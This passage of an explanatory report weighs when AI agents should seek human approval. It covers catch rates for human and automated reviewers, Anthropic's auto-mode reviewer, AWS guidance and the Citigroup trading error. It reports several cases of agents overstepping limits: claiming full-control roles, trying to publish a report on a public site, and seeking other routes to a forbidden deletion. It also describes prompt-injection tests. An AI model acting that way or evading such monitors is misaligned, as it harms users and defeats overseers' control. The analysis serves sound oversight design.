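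Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record, from committed ones, such as a payment or a final submission. A caseworker can correct a pending note, but withdrawing a filed document takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Safin and Balta also point out that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorises it. A manager's approval, for example, doesn't make deleted data any easier to recover.

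A deployer can borrow from existing work to rate reach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the scale of potential harm, the number of systems an agent can touch, and whether one action sets off others. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. If the scores were simply averaged, an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would get about 1.17 and be rated low risk.

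The same principle makes sense for individual actions, because sending a wrong email to every customer does damage even if the action scores well on everything else. It seems too coarse for whole agents. Long-term memory alone scores 3, so an agent that remembers past sessions and reads only public web pages is in the same tier as one that moves money.

The twelve dimensions leave out how soon someone would notice a mistake, which can determine whether it can still be undone. Suppose a company keeps backups for thirty days and nobody notices a billing error until the end of the quarter. The error was reversible in principle, but by then the company has deleted the last backup with the correct data.

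The last question matters because users can foresee what they ask for much better than the steps an agent infers. In one session inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the account. When the company graded real sessions for harm, it therefore gave separate scores, each from 0 to 10, for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible change in the local workspace, 7 was something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. Practitioners seem to draw the same distinction. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files.

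The table rates five actions that an invented online shop's agent might take. A production volume is a storage disk that holds live data.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | When would a mistake show? | Asked for or inferred? | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's workspace | Yes, from the version history | One project | At the next test | Usually asked for | Reviews the finished work |
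| Read customer records | No, once the data leave the company | Every customer in the file | Perhaps never | Often inferred | Limits beforehand which records the agent can read and where it can send them |
| Change a setting on live servers | Usually | Everyone who uses the service | Within minutes | Either | Watches, with a quick way to restore the old setting |
| Email all customers | No | Every customer | Within hours | Usually asked for | Approves the final text and the list of recipients |
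| Delete a production volume | Only from a separate backup | Everyone whose data it holds | When somebody needs the data | Often inferred | Approves the specific volume |

The strict rating for reading records depends on what else the agent can do with what it reads. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than others, yet 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Both answers are reasonable, because reading leaves the database unchanged but nobody can recall a copy that has reached an outsider.

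### When asking is worth the cost

Ratings narrow the choice, and a simple calculation can often settle it. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action runs. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L.

If the agent asks first, the company pays c, the cost of asking, which includes the delay. The reviewer stops a share d of the wrong actions (the catch rate), so an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L remains. The reviewer will also block some good actions. Call the chance of that f and its cost B, and it adds (1 − p) × f × B. Prior approval pays when these costs together come to less than p × L, which simplifies to:

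p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what it costs to have a reviewer.

The idea behind the rule dates back to at least 1970, when the engineer C. K. Chow showed that a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an item if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a rejection. Declining is now known as the reject option. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, compares the expected value of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. Neither needed a catch rate, the share of bad actions that a reviewer catches, because Chow assigned a fixed cost to each rejection and Horvitz's software asked users about their own goals. A deployer needs one because people asked to approve an agent's actions miss many of the bad ones.

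Suppose a reviewer catches 14% of wrong actions, about the same share as paid testers caught in an experiment discussed in the next section. Each request for review costs $3, roughly two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. The reviewer also blocks 1% of good actions, and each of those mistakes costs $20.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a production volume. The deletion has a 0.5% chance of being a mistake, which would cost $200,000. Asking a person costs about $3.20 and prevents 0.005 × 0.14 × $200,000 = $140 of expected loss, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent is about to edit a file in its workspace, where 2% of edits are wrong and a wrong one costs $5 to fix. Asking still costs about $3.20 but prevents only 0.02 × 0.14 × $5, or about one cent, of expected loss, so the agent should make the edit without asking.

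All these numbers are invented, and a real deployer will know p least well, since serious mistakes are too rare to count. In both cases, the answer stays the same even if the numbers are far off. Asking about the deletion is worthwhile as long as more than about one deletion in 9,000 is wrong. Asking about the edit would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught every mistake. A deployer that can't estimate p to within a factor of ten can still sort many of its actions correctly. It should be more careful with L, which must include what customers and other outsiders lose. A small firm that a $200,000 loss would bankrupt should also ask more readily than average losses alone would justify.

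The rule shows only when asking is better than not asking, which is a low standard. Each unchecked deletion has an expected loss of $1,000, and the reviewer reduces that by $140, to $860. Suppose instead that the storage system kept every deleted volume for a week, and restoring one cost $2,000. If somebody always noticed a mistake within the week, the expected loss would fall to $10 without any approval. Approval would then prevent only $1.40 of loss, less than the $3.20 it costs. Where a company can make an action reversible, it should usually do that first and then recalculate whether the action needs a reviewer.

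### How prompts compete for attention

The rule doesn't account for how many requests the reviewer has already seen, but in Anthropic's experiment the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. For the deletion above, that drop reduces the value of the check from $170 to $50.

Suppose the agent asks a person to approve each of fifty workspace edits before it reaches the deletion. Those prompts cost about $160 and prevent less than $1 of loss. They also reduce the value of the deletion check by $120, or $2.40 per trivial prompt. A team that enables every prompt to be safe may therefore have a weaker check on its most dangerous actions than a team that asks only about deletions.

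Whether to ask a person about an action of middling risk can depend on how many other prompts the reviewer gets. Suppose a change to a server setting is wrong 1% of the time, and each error costs $3,000. An attentive reviewer prevents $5.10 of expected loss, which justifies asking, but a tired one prevents only $1.50, which is too little. The deployer therefore can't judge each type of action separately. It can rank the types by expected loss (p × L) and start asking about those at the top, adding the next type only if the loss this prevents covers both the cost of asking and the added loss from reduced attention to the types above it.

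That fall will be steeper in some settings than in others. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones. A request might get more attention if it looked different or went to someone who hadn't already spent hours clicking through prompts. A deployer would have to test that with its own staff.

### Matching actions to a point of entry

Prior approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. A mistake that is hard to undo can cause a large loss, and reviewing only rare actions limits the total delay and the strain on the reviewer.

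Frequent or very fast actions need limits set beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief technology officer of DraftKings, an online betting company, told a conference in June 2026 that the business already handled trillions of transactions. No workforce could approve more than a tiny fraction of them. A cap on refund size, by contrast, applies to every refund without making anyone wait. It also lowers L for the refunds it allows.

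Limits work only if someone decides what they should be. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that the participants wrote themselves. The policies blocked the least overreach. Participants set most of their standing rules to "ask", so the policies mostly worked as prior approval, and people then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The result isn't evidence against firm limits, such as a password that can't open the production database, but it is a reason to have limits written by someone with the time and knowledge to refuse things in advance.

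Watching works only if a person can notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the loss occurs. On 6 May 2010 a watcher had about four and a half minutes. In a case described in a later section, an agent deleted production data in nine seconds. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while the agents were working. That works well when an agent keeps retrying a failed test or slowly rewrites the wrong part of a program, but it is no use against a single destructive command. A company can sometimes give people enough time to step in by slowing the action down. If a new setting goes to 1% of servers ten minutes before it goes to the rest, a person has a chance to see the errors while they are still few.

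People can review an action after it happens if they will still be able to undo it then. A team that reviews changes every Friday needs to be able to reverse them for more than a week. It should also consider what the agent does between reviews, because an agent can build twenty more changes on a wrong one. Even if each one is easy to reverse alone, untangling all of them can take days.

Someone also has to decide what triggers a request to a person. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the work always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent stops because it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. Under the rule, checkpoints suit actions with a large possible loss L, which the deployer knows in advance from the type of action. Escalation suits cases with an unusually high p, such as a customer request that contradicts the records, but it depends on the agent recognising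 its uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong about which volume to delete will never escalate, so an action with a very large L needs a checkpoint as well.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

An agent can ask once, before it begins, by presenting a plan. This saves a lot of waiting. At $3.20 a prompt, approvals for a forty-step task cost $128, while reading the plan with some care might take ten minutes, or $15. People also seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Rejecting a plan may mean only that the user wanted something different, however, and the next section discusses the limits of such rates as evidence.

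Reviewing a plan lets a person judge things they couldn't see in any single command. Someone who sees "move the shop to the new database, then remove the old one" can ask whether the old one should stay for a month. If they had to approve forty commands separately, that question would be easy to miss, because each command could look reasonable as a step towards something they never agreed to.

A plan's weakness is that it describes actions the agent has not yet worked out in detail. "Remove unused storage" sounds harmless, but the agent may later misjudge which storage is unused. An agent may also depart from its plan when a step fails. At Anthropic, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The user had wanted the report uploaded, but approving a plan to upload it would not have covered that destination. Even a request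 to approve a single action can mislead. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and getting a different result from the one expected.

It is therefore better for a person to approve the plan and for the agent to ask again just before any irreversible step, when it can name the exact volume or recipient. The software should also make the agent ask again before taking any type of action the plan did not include. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred confirmation at intermediate points to a single confirmation at the end. This preference is weaker evidence than a finding that such checks catch more errors, but people are more likely to switch off checks they dislike.

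### The scales of automation

According to Liu and colleagues, engineers have ranked ways of sharing work between people and machines since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level one the person does everything, and at level ten the computer acts and ignores the person. Levels five and six are the most useful for a deployer. At level five the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level six it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. If nobody answers, the action runs at level six but not at level five. A policy document may call both arrangements "human oversight", but the difference is very large when the action is deleting a production volume.

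In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that one system can be automated to different degrees for four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a coding agent could read logs and diagnose a fault without supervision, then propose a repair and wait for a person's approval before applying it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement.

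| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent, often without being able to take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies a password, or approves or rejects the action |
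| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, they take one agent with fixed abilities and ask it, at all five levels, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. When the user is the operator, the user searches for sources and the agent suggests queries. When the user is the approver, the same agent finds and analyses the sources, then asks the user to provide login details and confirm the format.

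These scales help a deployer see its options and describe them to staff. They are much less useful for choosing one, because they don't include how much a mistake would lose, how often a person would catch it, or how quickly they could react. Under these scales, a person who studies each request and one who clicks "yes" fifty times an hour both count as approvers. Feng and colleagues recognise this gap and leave open, among other problems, how to prevent rubber-stamping and how an agent could reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

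The level numbers also differ between scales. Feng and colleagues put approval of consequential actions at level 4, while Zheng and colleagues put supervised action, which includes approval among its safeguards, at level 3. If a contract specifies "level 4" without describing the arrangement, it could mean that a person approves consequential actions or that nobody supervises the individual steps.

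Treating a level as a measure of risk also causes trouble. Liu and colleagues place every agent whose user is only an observer in their highest risk tier. Safin and Balta consider such an agent workable even under strict compliance rules if it can only read outside sources. Their example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. Under the rule for asking, Safin and Balta's view is the better one here, since a wrong briefing does little damage by itself. That would change if the staff who read the dashboard stopped checking the law before acting on a briefing.

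### Amazon's guidance and Amazon's doubts

Amazon has published advice on how to use approvals, and one of its senior security engineers has questioned whether they work at speed. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends approval in tiers. Operations that only read data go ahead without a person. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to people outside the organisation need stricter approval, which might mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

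The classification should follow fixed rules. Malicious text could lead a language model that reads the same material as the agent to rate a dangerous action as safe. AWS would let a model contribute to the classification only if a rule-based layer rechecks its output. According to an engineering post by Anthropic, Claude Code instead uses a fixed list to allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. A model then judges the actions that neither this list nor the user's own rules have already allowed.

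Reviewers should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody responds in time, the approval request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe result, typically blocking the action, as at the fifth level of the 1978 scale. Blocking is a sensible default for a deletion, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave customers with neither the old database nor the new one. The agent should therefore ask for approval before the first step that would be awkward to leave unfinished.

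The middle tier is harder to justify. A coding agent makes changes all day, and on the figures used above, having a person review every workspace edit would waste money and attention. AWS warns that sending everything to people produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends standing approvals, which let later operations of the same pattern run without a new request. Each one should cover a specific command, form of input or resource, and AWS advises against blanket approvals for a whole type of operation. Somebody must be able to revoke each approval, and high-risk operations should either be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. A standing approval is a limit set beforehand, so the middle tier works best when such limits gradually replace case-by-case approvals.

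Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, is more sceptical. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his argument to The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares the task with answering alarms in an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less careful after weeks of false ones, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* makes clear that he objects to human approval at a high rate and does not want to abolish human oversight.

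He also describes a problem that better attention would not solve. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it. If it learns only that it lacks permission to delete, it looks for another way to get the same result. According to The Next Web, Brandwine's team got much better results by telling the agent why the action was forbidden, for instance because it would disrupt production, though he gives no figures for the improvement. If he is right, a refusal should count towards the catch rate only when the agent doesn't then do the same damage another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach.

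Amazon sets fixed bans on destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task, instead of requiring constant approval. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. By Elish's test, holding that person responsible is fair only if they were also able to restrict the agent's access. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, likewise called for stricter controls, access limits and continuous monitoring in November 2026, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026).

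The guidance and Brandwine agree about actions of very low and very high risk. Neither recommends that a person approve every file an agent reads, and his argument about repetition barely applies to a deletion that comes up twice a year. They disagree about the many changes of moderate risk, where the answer depends on how fast a reviewer's attention fades. Brandwine supports his view with experience and analogy. The catch rates in Anthropic's experiment also support it, although Anthropic sells the alternative.

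Amazon has also added human review where it thought the risk justified it. In March 2026, after a series of outages, it began to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon disputed how much AI contributed to the outages, maintaining that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The requirement is compatible with Brandwine's view because a senior engineer reviewing a finished change before it goes live has more time than someone answering several prompts a minute. But it covers every AI-assisted change by those engineers, so as they produce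 more code with AI, their seniors could face the same flood of requests he warns about.

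## What human reviewers and automated reviewers catch

A permission prompt helps only if the person answering it notices when something is wrong. Before Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, it measured how often people notice and ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

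The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Over a long session people's catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, as the last section noted, while the program's stayed flat. Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
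| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, or about 5%. This is an estimate of what a person would add at a company that already has an automated reviewer. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have stopped about 16, so the commands that got past the program seem to have been harder for people too. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

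The deletion in the last section has an expected loss of $1,000 (a 0.5% chance of losing $200,000). A person reviewing alone prevents about $140 of that loss, while the program alone prevents about $890 and leaves $110. If a person then checks what the program has allowed and catches 5% of the remaining mistakes, the extra check prevents about $6. Asking the person costs about $3, so the check is still worth its cost, but not by much. It is worth its cost only if at least about one deletion in 360 is wrong, compared with one in 9,000 for a person reviewing without the program. If people catch only 2% of what the program misses, the extra check prevents about $2, which is less than it costs. With a good automated reviewer in place, prior approval by a person makes sense only for actions with a very large possible loss.

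Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and could not know what its owner wanted. Engineers protecting their own database might look harder. Other features of the design probably helped the testers. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes look like sensible steps. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which a deployer would need to know to judge the full burden of asking people to approve commands. The gap between people and the program is still very wide. Engineers who caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers would catch only 68%.

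### Approval rates and real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic reads as a sign that many people click without reviewing. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because careful reviewers would also approve most prompts. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands. Distinguishing careful from careless reviewing required a planted dangerous command.

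The contrast with plans, which users reject 39% of the time, has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports no experiment in which it planted a dangerous step in a plan, so the 39% can't be converted into a catch rate. Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

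Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automated reviewer. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the two scales described in the last section. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

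These are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes could compare differently across all sessions. In an invented example consistent with Anthropic's published figures, people run 10,000 sessions in each mode. With manual approval, the safety systems flag 100 sessions, of which 6 contain serious harm. With the automated reviewer, they flag 300, perhaps because unattended sessions run longer, and 7 contain serious harm. The harmful share of flagged sessions is much lower with the automated reviewer (about 2% rather than 6%), although one more session contains serious harm.

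Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is the judgment the automated reviewer most often gets wrong. If both models make the same mistake, the grading model would count some of the harm that the reviewer let through as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it adds less support than its use of real sessions might suggest.

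### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), most actions never reach the AI reviewer. Besides the read-only tools and the actions covered by the user's narrower rules, both already mentioned, edits to files inside the project folder skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, goes to a quick filter, a model that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and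 asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. The drawback is that if, for example, a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

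Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The slower check makes the reviewer much less annoying and somewhat less safe:

| | Quick filter alone | Quick filter, then slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Out of 1,000 ordinary actions, the filter alone would block 85 and the full process blocks 4. Keeping only the filter for safety could leave users less safe. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may switch a reviewer off or grant the agent broader permissions, which leaves them with no protection. A stricter reviewer is more practical where an administrator has locked the settings so that users can't do this.

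The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the project's shared history. The request relates to the action but doesn't authorise it. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, but the testers in the experiment did not, so their 5% catch rate on the program's misses may underestimate how many an engineer would catch when supervising their own task.

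Two outside companies have since tested the system for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic harmful actions into real coding sessions. The automated reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo kept part of its test set hidden from Anthropic, and on that part the improved reviewer caught about half of the actions it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond examples Anthropic had seen.

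Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious text could turn an agent against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. That is very weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even with permission checks bypassed. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automated reviewer. That reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked without it. OpenAI has since released a new version.

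### What independent studies find about people

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency, the tendency to check an automated system too little. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. People who use agents are nearly always in that position. They have to pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

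Reviewers who have only one job still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager can therefore learn very little from a reviewer's stated confidence.

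Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it.

Participants' attention also faded quickly after a visible failure. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that a company can't rely on one memorable failure to keep its reviewers alert.

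Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the basket on the screen held two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

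Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even expert reviewers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy fell too.

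### Whether a person can overrule the program

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The second result contradicts an assumption behind many policies, that a person and a program together must do at least as well as either alone.

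The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with AI outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people using the AI managed 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

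In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 420 newer papers. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

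In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision and could overrule the AI in either direction. A deployer can instead let either the person or the program block an action, with neither able to release what the other has blocked. The combined catch rate is then at least as high as that of the better reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, this arrangement would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. However, it also gives good actions two chances of being wrongly refused.

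If the program instead refers suspicious actions to a person who can approve them, the system stops only what that person catches. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the program blocked. If the program had only asked them about those commands, and they had answered the same way, the two together would have stopped 137, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a command that a program had flagged, so this estimate is pessimistic.

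Yan's independent experiment, which the last section cited for its results on standing rules, also compared people who decided on every action with people who decided only on those a model referred to them (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The participants, who came from outside the software industry, supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In the second, the model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, but people blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

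Not all of those approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people might welcome it. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%. The simulation also involved no real accounts. Even so, referring the right actions to people did not make them stricter.

Claude Code mostly avoids this weakness, because a blocked action normally stays blocked and the agent has to find another way. After repeated blocks, however, it returns to manual approval. By then the agent has tried several actions that the program flagged as dangerous, and the decision passes to a user who may well have been busy with other work. If the agent can reach a production system, a deployer might do better to end the session and have someone take a fresh look at the task.

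### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm about £61.6 million in total for weak trading controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, imposed £33.9 million of that and explained its decision in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) imposed the rest. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a single typing error on 2 May 2022 got past the trader, the software and two monitoring teams.

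The trader meant to sell US$58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth several thousand dollars, which created an order to sell US$444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the software used −1 in place of the index price. The total therefore appeared as −58,000,000, which looked right, when it should have been about 444 billion.

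A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. Most were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click without reading the list. One soft limit applied to the size of the whole basket, but because the feed had failed, its warning showed only that the total could not be found. The hard blocks removed US$248 billion of the order. A last pop-up correctly showed the remaining total of about US$196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

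Citigroup's systems rejected another US$7 billion, and an execution algorithm began to sell the remaining US$189 billion in small pieces meant to last all day. While it ran, automatic controls suspended orders worth US$163 billion. Staff covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about the size of the orders and did not escalate them. As European markets fell, they phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader cancelled them.

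The trader found the mistake after 11 minutes by opening a different system, which measures the firm's market exposure. It showed a negative position of US$800 million that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about US$1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, but the firm had already sold US$1.4 billion of shares, and it lost US$48 million.

Fixed limits stopped or suspended more than 90% of the order by value, while the person confirmed it twice. But the person also ended the order, once they could compare an independent figure with a number they already expected. A confirmation box gives people much less information to judge by, especially after hundreds of warnings and a check that seemed to pass. The FCA concluded that one more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such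 a block since 2013. London added one, set at US$4 billion, eleven days after the error.

### Green's objection and the conditions for useful review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. A rule that a person must check an algorithm's decisions eases officials' worries that the algorithm is inaccurate or unfair. If the person can't catch the errors, the public gets a flawed algorithm and a false sense of security, and the agency can deny responsibility for the harm. Without the rule, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

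Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to a company that gives an agent access to customer data because "a human approves every change". If that person catches 14% of dangerous changes, the other 86% get through while the company tells its customers that someone is in control. Elish's worry about misplaced blame is relevant here too.

The evidence is uneven on whether human reviewers do better with fewer prompts, clear consequences, enough time and the authority to refuse. The usual argument for these conditions is that badly arranged review causes the failures described above.

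Fewer prompts should help, for the reasons given in the last section, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which reviewers tire. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. But the testers caught just 17% even when they were fresh, so fewer prompts can't be enough on their own.

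Stating the consequences clearly looks more promising. Yan's prompts named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and people blocked about 60% of the overreach. They also saw a bad action every two or three prompts, which probably kept them suspicious, so we can't credit the wording alone. The browser study shows that a clearer display can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' results improved with time and feedback. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain part of the gain, but it is larger than any gain from the new display.

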